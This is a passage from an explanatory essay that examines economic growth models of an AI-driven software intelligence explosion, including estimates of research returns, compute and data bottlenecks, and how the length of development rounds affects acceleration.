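- λ is the gain from more labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they repeat each other's work.
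- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is L^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of human researchers, A rises while L doesn't, so growth slows. Companies can keep growth steady only by continually hiring more researchers, as the chip makers did.

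Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the labour it supplies is proportional to software quality. A then takes the place of L, and apart from a constant,

growth rate = A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of software quality doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. This threshold is the same as E = 1 in the earlier discussion of self-sustaining acceleration, because here E = 1 + λ − β. The ratio r is also the exchange rate from the examples above, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort.

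The assumption that labour is proportional to software quality is exactly right when better software reduces the compute needed to run an AI researcher. If that compute halves, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. But most measurements of software progress concern the compute needed to train a model, and a gain in training efficiency gives a company better AI researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that these gains raise the effective number of researchers proportionally, which they admit is potentially questionable. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a model trained with twice as much effective compute is worth.

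### A loop that accelerates and a loop that fades

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency gains from software improvements alone.

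The table compares this with a steady loop and with a fading loop, where λ − β is −0.2, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. All times are in months.

| Doubling | Accelerating (0.39) | Steady (0) | Fading (−0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Third | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine together | 17 | 41 | 75 |

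In the accelerating loop, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Each doubling is so much shorter than the last that, if nothing interfered, infinitely many would fit into 19 months. But Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because software will run into computational and physical limits.

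The starting pace matters as much as the acceleration. If software quality only triples each year, as an older estimate suggests, the first doubling takes 7.6 months, and reaching the tenfold point takes 29 months instead of 17.

All three loops start at today's pace, so they leave out any jump in speed when AI takes over from human researchers. With a large enough jump, even a loop with an r below 1 could produce an explosion in the broad sense, as in the earlier test case of the slowing laboratory.

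### Estimates of r

The numbers in this example come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. For each field, they measured research effort by counting published papers, assuming that more productive researchers publish more. They measured results using existing estimates of how fast software had improved on average. They then used these data to narrow a wide range of possible values for λ and β.

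The researchers had very little data to narrow their estimate. For each field, they had one average rate of improvement instead of a year-by-year record, so they had to assume steady progress. Epoch AI used the same method in its earlier work and describes it as updating on a single data point.

Computer chess has much better records. Whenever the developers of Stockfish change the program, they measure how much stronger it has become. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at about 0.83, just under the threshold.

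| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Solvers for logic problems such as 3-SAT | Above 1 | 1.28 to 6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | Above 1 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
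| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |

The ranges are 90% intervals, except for chess, which has a 95% interval. Two of Ho and Whitfill's three ranges include values below 1. A fully automated loop would fade quickly at the low end of the reinforcement learning range. At the high end of the language model range, it would accelerate far faster than in the 17-month example.

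The estimates of r are above 1 in most of these fields. Epoch AI finds it very plausible that r is above 1 for AI software, but gives more weight to chess because it has the best data. It would be odd if the only field with good data were also the only one with low returns, though improving a chess program is a much narrower task than improving a language model. All the software estimates are far above the 0.25 to 0.32 estimated for the US economy, so science and industry in general are a poor guide to AI software.

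### An unrealistic exponent

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The standard version of the model requires λ to be no higher than 1, because researchers working at the same time tend to duplicate each other's efforts. Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They attribute the high estimate to a shortage of data, and hope that the ratio r is still about right.

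When research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, the equation requires β times the growth rate of software quality to equal λ times the growth rate of research effort. The two growth rates therefore determine the ratio λ/β, but not λ and β separately. For example, a λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 fits the growth rates as well as a λ of 0.70 with a β of 0.505, because the ratio is the same.

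The choice makes a large difference to the forecast, because the ratio determines whether progress accelerates while the difference λ − β determines how quickly. Halving both numbers leaves r at 1.39 but almost doubles the wait:

| λ | β | Each doubling compared with the last | Months until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 | 370-fold |
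| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 | 4,000-fold |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 87% | 32 | 130,000-fold |

The last column may matter more than the dates. With a λ of 0.70, software has to become 130,000 times as good before progress is ten times as fast, so the loop has much more time to hit a limit first. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the effects of AI automation, uses a λ of 0.4 and an r of 1.25. With those values, progress would become ten times as fast only after more than six years and a three-trillion-fold improvement in software. It's hard to believe software has that much room to improve. A loop can therefore have an r clearly above 1 without ever producing a dramatic acceleration.

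A high λ also gives absurd results if the workforce suddenly grows. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it now employs. If labour rose 1,000-fold overnight, a λ of 1.40 would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, and software quality would double every 12 minutes. Even with a λ of 0.70, software quality would double about once a day.

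No AI company could learn anything useful from a 12-minute training experiment, however many researchers it had. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation doesn't limit how much research can happen in parallel, even though some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. Economists have tested the equation mostly on inputs and outputs that grow by a few per cent a year. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which extra researchers help less when there are far more of them than the current software can make use of, but its parameters are harder to estimate. So the equation is more useful for judging whether a loop would speed up than for predicting a date.

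### Why the true r could be lower

AI companies bought far more chips during the years these estimates cover, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from researchers. Ho and Whitfill's second method, which uses OpenAI's growth after November 2022 instead of counting papers, shows how much this can matter. In a typical year, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. These are growth rates of 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1 in natural logarithms.

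If staff are the only research input, r is 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3. But the company's researchers also needed compute for their experiments, and compute made up about two-thirds of research spending. Weighting the two inputs by their shares gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

Counting compute as an input is enough to move r across the threshold. If experiments also need more compute than a fixed stock of chips can supply, the effective returns to labour alone are even lower.

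Rising compute can inflate estimates of r in another way, because some methods, such as the transformer, bring most of their gains at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of software quality and training compute. Suppose training compute is 100 units. Raising software quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing unless training compute also rises. While compute was growing every year, nobody would have noticed this ceiling, and people would have credited all the gains to research.

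They also offer a good reply to this worry. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected more compute each year. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed number of chips, but a company that couldn't get more chips would start looking for them. We can't tell from past data how many such methods exist.

### Why the true r could be higher

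Most estimates of r measure only pretraining, so they leave out improvements in post-training and scaffolding, which have both been very important for agents. If these improvements account for a larger share of the progress than of the effort, the true r is higher than the estimates.

The measures of research effort may also overstate its growth because they leave out work done outside the leading AI companies. Some of that work has contributed to language models. For example, residual connections, which let information skip over some of a network's layers, came to the transformer from computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If so, including universities would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. But ideas from universities may be less useful to a company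 if nobody has tested them at large scale.

Better AI researchers may also contribute more than the equation implies. The equation treats a doubling of capability like a doubling of headcount, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does. That seems wrong, and if it is, improvements in capability could strengthen the loop more than the estimates of r suggest.

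However, if AI capability has grown more slowly than training efficiency, a measure of r based on capability would be lower. The sources of error don't all bias estimates of r in the same direction, and the size of each is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill conclude that analysts have learned most of what they can from the existing data. They propose experiments instead, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover.

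### An estimate without full automation

Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability, which the standard equation combines. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of compute on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. In his model, people always keep some tasks, though their share can shrink towards zero, and the loop accelerates only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough.

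If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster but still has to wait for people to do theirs. Improving only capability lets AI take on more tasks, but the company has to spread the same automated workforce over all of them. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both have to be above 1.

He measures efficiency by the falling cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance, combined with estimates from training. This fits the theory better, because the cost of running models determines how many AI researchers a company can have. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92 / 0.86, so r is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

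Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none that are longer. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people were doing 10% of the work, one doubling would leave them with 4%. He attributes just under half of the growth in time horizons to software and estimates returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

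The capability estimate is probably too optimistic, because length is only one of the things that make a task hard for AI. At OpenAI, for example, AI's success varies widely between kinds of work. A short task that needs good judgement could hold up research long after agents can finish month-long programming projects.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from ranges he considered plausible, and the loop accelerated in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose and on a model that leaves out compute for experiments. The model also doesn't cover full automation, and it includes AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency.

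The simulation is more useful for identifying the most important measurement, which is the rate of efficiency growth. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an acceleration, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

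Tadepalli's method also has a flaw. It divides the growth of results by the growth of effort, as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI. Erdil and colleagues examined this shortcut in computer chess and found that it probably overestimated r substantially. An estimate of 1.07 is so close to the threshold that even a small overestimate could mean the true value is below it.

### Whether today's loop is strong enough

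All these estimates of r concern what would happen if AI did all or nearly all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead test whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain its own acceleration while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research, which is r. They take software quality and research inputs to have both roughly tripled each year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
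2. The gain in research effort from each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR used to measure acceleration at Anthropic.
3. The number of index points gained from better software. Across past models, the slope is about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute.

The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each index point has to increase research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to increase Anthropic's research effort by 15%.

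To estimate the actual gain, they start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code. Studies at the time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in their own output. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is

ln 4 / 16 = 1.39 / 16 ≈ 0.087,

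or about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the staff would have become more than nine times as productive.

The 9% figure is more likely too high than too low, because staff probably overestimated their gains and their labour is only part of what goes into research. If staff contribute one-third of research effort and compute contributes the rest, a fourfold gain for staff raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or less than 3% per point.

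The 15% threshold is less secure. It depends on software quality tripling each year, but Ho's best guess for all software progress is a tenfold annual gain. If research inputs still tripled, r would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to roughly 7%. The loop would then already pass the test on the staff's own figure. Another estimate puts the annual gain for pretraining at the largest scales at 2.5-fold, which would raise the threshold to 18%. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and describe it as a first draft.

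An average over 16 points can also hide a rise in the gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 made researchers much more productive, while going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 hardly helped them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which it would be unlikely to allow if the models weren't useful. If the first eight points since early 2025 raised productivity by 30% in total, or about 3% each, the last eight must have raised it by about 15% each for the overall gain to be fourfold. That 15% is right at the threshold. Nobody has published the data needed to check whether the gains were spread this way.

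One experiment suggests that current agents may run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR had an agent look for ways to train NanoGPT, a small language model, faster. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% of extra speed. The agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress had roughly stopped by the time it had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agent to an apple picker who quickly takes everything within reach and then gets little from further effort. But the results come from a single run, and a more capable model might find improvements that this agent could not.

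### Why the two calculations differ

Chan and colleagues describe radical acceleration within 17 months of the point when AI can do all the research. This is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that today's feedback loop is too weak to sustain any acceleration.

The same formula covers both situations. Under full automation, 1% better software brings 1% more research effort, so the last two quantities in the product multiply to 1 and the loop's strength equals r. At present, by the staff's own figure, they multiply to 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, so 1% better software brings at most about 0.56% more research effort. With the r of 1.39 from the 17-month example, today's loop would have a strength of 0.78, still below 1. With the r of 1.89 that Ho and Whitfill found for language models, it would already be just above 1.

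Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Cunningham and Whitfill say in their METR note that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The papers disagree about the value of r. If it is exactly 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, even full automation would only keep software improving at a steady percentage rate, unless better AI researchers contribute more than you would expect from their number alone. If it is 1.39, full automation would make software progress accelerate until r fell or some other input ran short.

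## Whether computing power, data or human work would stall the loop

An automated AI company could have more researchers than it could use and still run short of compute for experiments, training data or, unless AI could do every part of the research, human work. Whether a shortage would stall the loop depends on how far the company could substitute what it had plenty of for what it lacked.

### Substitutes and complements

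Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if each needs the other. Gas and electricity are substitutes for heating a house, while cars and drivers are complements in a taxi firm. One formula covers both cases:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, L is research labour, E is compute for experiments, and ρ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If L and E are both 1, so is R. Suppose AI then multiplies L while E stays at 1.

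With ρ = −1, the formula simplifies to 2/(1/L + 1/E). A hundredfold rise in labour multiplies research effort by 2/(0.01 + 1), or about 1.98, and even unlimited labour would only double it. With ρ = ½, the same rise multiplies research effort by (½ × 10 + ½)², or about 30, and adding more labour can keep raising it without limit.

| Labour | Effort if ρ = −1 | Effort if ρ = −¼ | Effort if ρ = ½ |
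|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.3 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 8.3 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | Unlimited |

With ρ = −¼, labour and compute are only mild complements. Chan and colleagues think a leading developer's chips could supply roughly a thousandfold rise in labour, which would then raise research effort about eightfold. That could be enough for an explosion in the broad sense, though the ceiling would eventually end the acceleration.

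*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what each case implies for a loop on a fixed stock of chips. If labour and compute are substitutes, the loop accelerates whenever r, the returns to research, is above 1. If they are complements, the loop can keep accelerating only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. On the borderline between the two cases, where ρ is 0 and R is the square root of L × E, doubling labour raises research effort by only 41%, so r has to be above 2 for the loop to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate of r is 1.89.

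### Evidence from four AI companies

To find out which case AI research resembles, Whitfill and Wu collected yearly figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee.

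They measured the response by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The estimate was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation, measuring E by how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, rather than by raw compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

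The two answers differ because the largest models grew so quickly. Suppose the price of a computation halves, researchers' pay doubles, and the largest model comes to need ten times as much compute. Raw compute is now cheaper relative to researchers. But an experiment at a hundredth of the largest model's size costs five times as much as before, while pay has only doubled, so experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers. In both calculations, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Going by the price of raw compute, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, which suggests that compute can substitute for researchers. Going by the cost of experiments, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

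Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Research compute then cancels out of the second calculation, so the estimate depends only on whether companies employed fewer people as labour became more expensive relative to compute, after allowing for the size of their training runs. They didn't, but companies racing to expand might have kept hiring even if compute could substitute for workers.

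The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to imply that compute and researchers are complements. All the data also come from human researchers, who may use compute differently from thousands of AI agents working in parallel.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an easy way to learn more would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

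### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

Which of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates applies depends on whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments do have to grow this way, and say the evidence on whether they have to is mixed.

Developers already train a series of small models, plot the errors against compute and extend the curve to predict how a large model will perform. If results from a model a thousandth of the size carry over reliably, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same computing power. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain doesn't change whether the loop accelerates. To make a difference, the gain would have to keep growing, for instance because AI systems kept getting better at extrapolating.

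Extrapolation from small runs has already gone wrong in one important case. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used small models to work out how developers should divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. Their rule called for too little text, and other researchers corrected it in 2022. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the corrected rule was 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 levels of compute, so a developer following the old one would have wasted nearly three-quarters of its compute. The error came only partly from using small models. Kaplan and colleagues also left some of the weights out of their count and used the same warm-up period for every run, which more careful small experiments could have avoided.

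In the full account of the MIT FutureTech experiments on where software progress came from, Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the switch to the transformer and the corrected rule, both of which help more as compute grows. They estimate that all the improvements of those years together gave small models less than a 100-fold gain. A researcher who tests a new idea only on small models may therefore miss its main benefit, so a shortage of compute could prevent people from discovering good methods as well as from using them.

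This is also a problem for anyone extrapolating past software progress. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger transformers that use only some of their weights at a time. Their efficiency advantage appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against the older LSTM design, but stays at twofold when measured against an ordinary transformer. The growth against the LSTM needs only larger training runs, not new discoveries, so that part of the measured progress would stop on a fixed stock of chips.

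Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the case where software progress would have been half as fast without growth in training compute. Estimates of r would then halve, from 1.39 to 0.70 in Chan and colleagues' example and from 1.89 to 0.95 in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, so neither loop would accelerate. Forethought expects that most shortages would not prevent an explosion, but says a lack of growth in training compute could very plausibly block it.

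However, the largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million weights, so their figures for 2023 rely on a long extrapolation. They also ran no experiments on training data and left out reinforcement learning and scaffolding. Cunningham and colleagues' reply applies here too. They argue that companies would look for other methods if they couldn't get more chips, and note that university researchers, who have few chips, already do this to some extent.

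Chan and colleagues list several other ways around a compute shortage. Better software can reduce the compute that experiments need, researchers can favour approaches that need less of it, and some improvements, such as faster code, need almost no experiments. These would help, but a company that relied on them would be choosing its research by what it had enough compute to test. Compute still looks like the most serious possible bottleneck, since a shortage could push r below the threshold instead of only delaying progress.

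### Whether the data would run out

The shortage of internet text expected after 2028 matters less than it seems to a loop driven by better software alone, because such a loop wouldn't need a growing supply of text. Forethought points out that better software gets the same capability from less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in any number of experiments.

The loop would need better data, which so far has come mostly from people. Companies filter out bad web pages, pay experts to demonstrate their work, and build practice tasks out of software that people have written. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training.

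Once AI systems were better than human experts, they would have to make their own training data. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers already produces solutions better than any in the human data. A model can also think for a long time about a problem, and its successor can learn to give the resulting answer immediately. Both methods use a lot of computing power, so they ease the data shortage partly by increasing the demand for compute.

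Forethought expects this to slow the loop without preventing it from accelerating. If every step takes 50% longer, each can still be shorter than the one before. In Chan and colleagues' example, progress would then become ten times as fast after about 26 months instead of 17. This assumes that every step is lengthened by the same factor. Each doubling in the example takes 76% as long as the last, so the acceleration would disappear if that factor grew by about a third with every doubling. Forethought argues that the difficulty should be roughly equal at each stage, but nobody has measured it.

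Training data could also be scarce for new methods. Today's models are good at working with the transformer because they were trained on millions of blog posts, questions and programs about it. If an AI system invented a replacement, a few papers written by that system wouldn't be enough for models that need many examples to learn. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". AI that had surpassed human researchers could fall behind them again after such a discovery, until it had generated enough varied examples or found a more efficient way to learn.

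#### How much past progress came from data

Ho and Millidge both suspect that better data explains much of the measured progress in algorithms. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever remains after subtracting the effect of compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by separating improvements in models from improvements in data. Their models ranged from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2. Their datasets ranged from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to a 2025 collection drawn from the whole internet, whose makers had trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. The newer data seemed to account for most of the progress, though they warn that it would be naive to conclude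 that the work on models was much less important.

Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the gain to the transformer, but Patel and Han's comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. A large change in design followed by years of better data would therefore fit both results. The size of the data effect is still in doubt, because Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency.

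If Millidge is right, whether the loop stalls depends on which kind of data work produced the gains. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text gives a one-off boost, since a company can throw out the same bad pages only once. Data for post-training may be easier to keep improving, because AI systems could help design new practice tasks.

### Work that AI can't do

If people still did a tenth of the tasks in AI research and everything else took no time, Thorstad's bottleneck would limit the speed-up to a factor of ten. That limit assumes the tasks are perfect complements, but doing one task very well can sometimes make up for doing another badly. For example, an automated team that could test every idea would depend less on a person's judgement about which ideas to test.

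In Tadepalli's model, the ceiling with unlimited AI labour is the share of tasks that only people can do, raised to the power −1/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With a human share of 10%, the ceiling is 10 if σ is 0, about 370 at his central value of 0.61, and over 700,000 at the top of his range, 0.83. The same human share could therefore be a serious bottleneck or almost irrelevant, and existing estimates of σ are too uncertain to settle which. The ceiling also rises as the human share shrinks, which is why the loop in his model can accelerate without full automation.

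*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider set of loops. Better software can help design better chips, which can then run more AI researchers. Better software and chips can also raise economic output, which pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

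Software and hardware loops can accelerate together even if neither would alone. Suppose 1% better software makes software progress 0.8% faster and hardware progress 0.4% faster, while 1% better hardware makes software progress 0.3% faster and hardware progress 0.5% faster. To accelerate alone, each loop would need an effect of 1 on its own progress, so software falls short by 0.2 and hardware by 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for linked loops, in which the pair accelerates if the product of the cross-effects is larger than the product of the shortfalls. This pair accelerates because the cross-effects multiply to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and the shortfalls to only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

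In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, an explosion in the strictest sense, within six years. The six-year figure is best read as a sign that growth becomes very fast in the model. The simulation starts with software research fully automated, which AI companies haven't achieved yet.

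The wider loops could get around a shortage of chips, but slowly. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. If these subjective estimates are roughly right, the loops most likely to accelerate are the ones that have to wait for new factories.

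### Whether the acceleration would stay narrow

If progress sped up only in the narrow capabilities that feed the loop, AI might improve very quickly at optimising code and proving theorems, but much more slowly at managing a hospital ward. The economy would then change far less than people might expect from the pace of research. Even some sciences could lag, because feedback in fields such as biology is often slow, noisy and expensive.

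Progress in one narrow area could spread to others if it produced a better way to learn. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can train a network to master either game. The transformer, which researchers designed for text, also works for images, sound and controlling agents. Forethought argues that an AI system working only inside a data centre could discover an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does. Companies could then collect enough examples of most jobs within months, instead of the years or decades that today's methods would need.

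This argument is good on the generality of learning algorithms, but it assumes AI would find one much more efficient than today's. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that developers have made learning algorithms much more efficient in recent years, and thinks they have mostly widened and improved the data instead. If so, the loop would depend on an improvement that past software progress did little to achieve. Forethought also accepts that skills learned through reinforcement learning still transfer to other tasks only to a limited extent. Companies might therefore have to build practice tasks for most parts of AI research before the loop could start.

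#### Growth spurts

Even within AI research, AI could speed up only a few parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up while AI improves one part of the process and slows when that part has little room left to improve. For example, if a company's code uses 50% of its chips' capacity, perfect code would run at most twice as fast.

AI probably helps most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and least with new network designs, which take a lot of computing power to test. Yet in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the change from the LSTM to the transformer produced 72% of the efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. AI may therefore be speeding up the kinds of work that have contributed less to long-run progress.

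A temporary spurt and the start of a lasting acceleration would look the same at first. METR's estimate that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast is compatible with either. Progress staying fast after the easiest parts of the process had approached their limits would be a sign of lasting acceleration. A series of spurts could also produce lasting acceleration, if AI learned to improve the next part of the process before the gains from the last one ran out.

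### Power, money and local opposition

A software-driven loop would run on chips that companies already own, so a shortage of electricity or building sites wouldn't directly stop it. Such shortages matter much more to the wider loops through hardware and the economy, but they would also slow software progress if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the best improvements need ever more compute.

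Companies can't increase their spending at the current rate for long. A budget of $10 billion that tripled every year would pass $60 trillion in eight years, roughly twice the annual output of the United States. AI companies also pay for their growth largely with investors' money rather than revenue, so growth could stop much sooner if investors lost confidence. Cunningham and colleagues add that even small delays in releasing models would reduce the revenue available for more chips.

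Local opposition is already leading developers to cancel data centre projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American projects were cancelled for this reason in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

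## How fast the loop could run and where it would stop

If none of these shortages stalls the loop, its speed depends largely on the generation time, the delay between an improved AI system and the next one it helps to build. The growth equation leaves out this delay by assuming that each improvement immediately speeds up research on the next. In a paper for Forethought, Toby Ord adds the delay back and finds that it has surprisingly large effects.

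### Why smooth equations reach infinity

In most models of the loop, software improves at a rate proportional to A^E, where A is the level of the software and E is the strength of the loop. If E is even slightly above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, so the modeled software level reaches infinity on a definite date.

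Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gives a short solution. If A starts at 1 and the exponent is (n + 1)/n, then

A(t) = (n / (n − t))^n,

which becomes infinite at t = n. With an exponent of 1.1, that happens at t = 10. Halfway there, A is 1,024, compared with 148 for ordinary exponential growth from the same start. An exponent of 1.01 only postpones infinity to t = 100.

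Ord points out that this result depends on using powers of A. If the speed is A × log A instead, growth accelerates forever without reaching infinity. The doubling times then shrink roughly like the earlier series of 12 months divided by 1, 2, 3 and so on, which has no finite total. A loop might behave like this if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation because he found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". But it is a narrow case, since a speed of A × (log A)² is enough to reach infinity.

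### Why the length of a round matters

A real feedback loop moves in steps. When a microphone picks up its own speaker 30 metres away, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough for a smooth equation to describe the growth well. The steps in AI development can last months.

If every round takes the same time, the loop can never reach infinity, because by any given date it has completed a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount. For example, a system that starts at 1 and adds its own square in every round goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If it instead grew continuously, at a rate per round equal to its square, it would reach infinity by the end of the first round.

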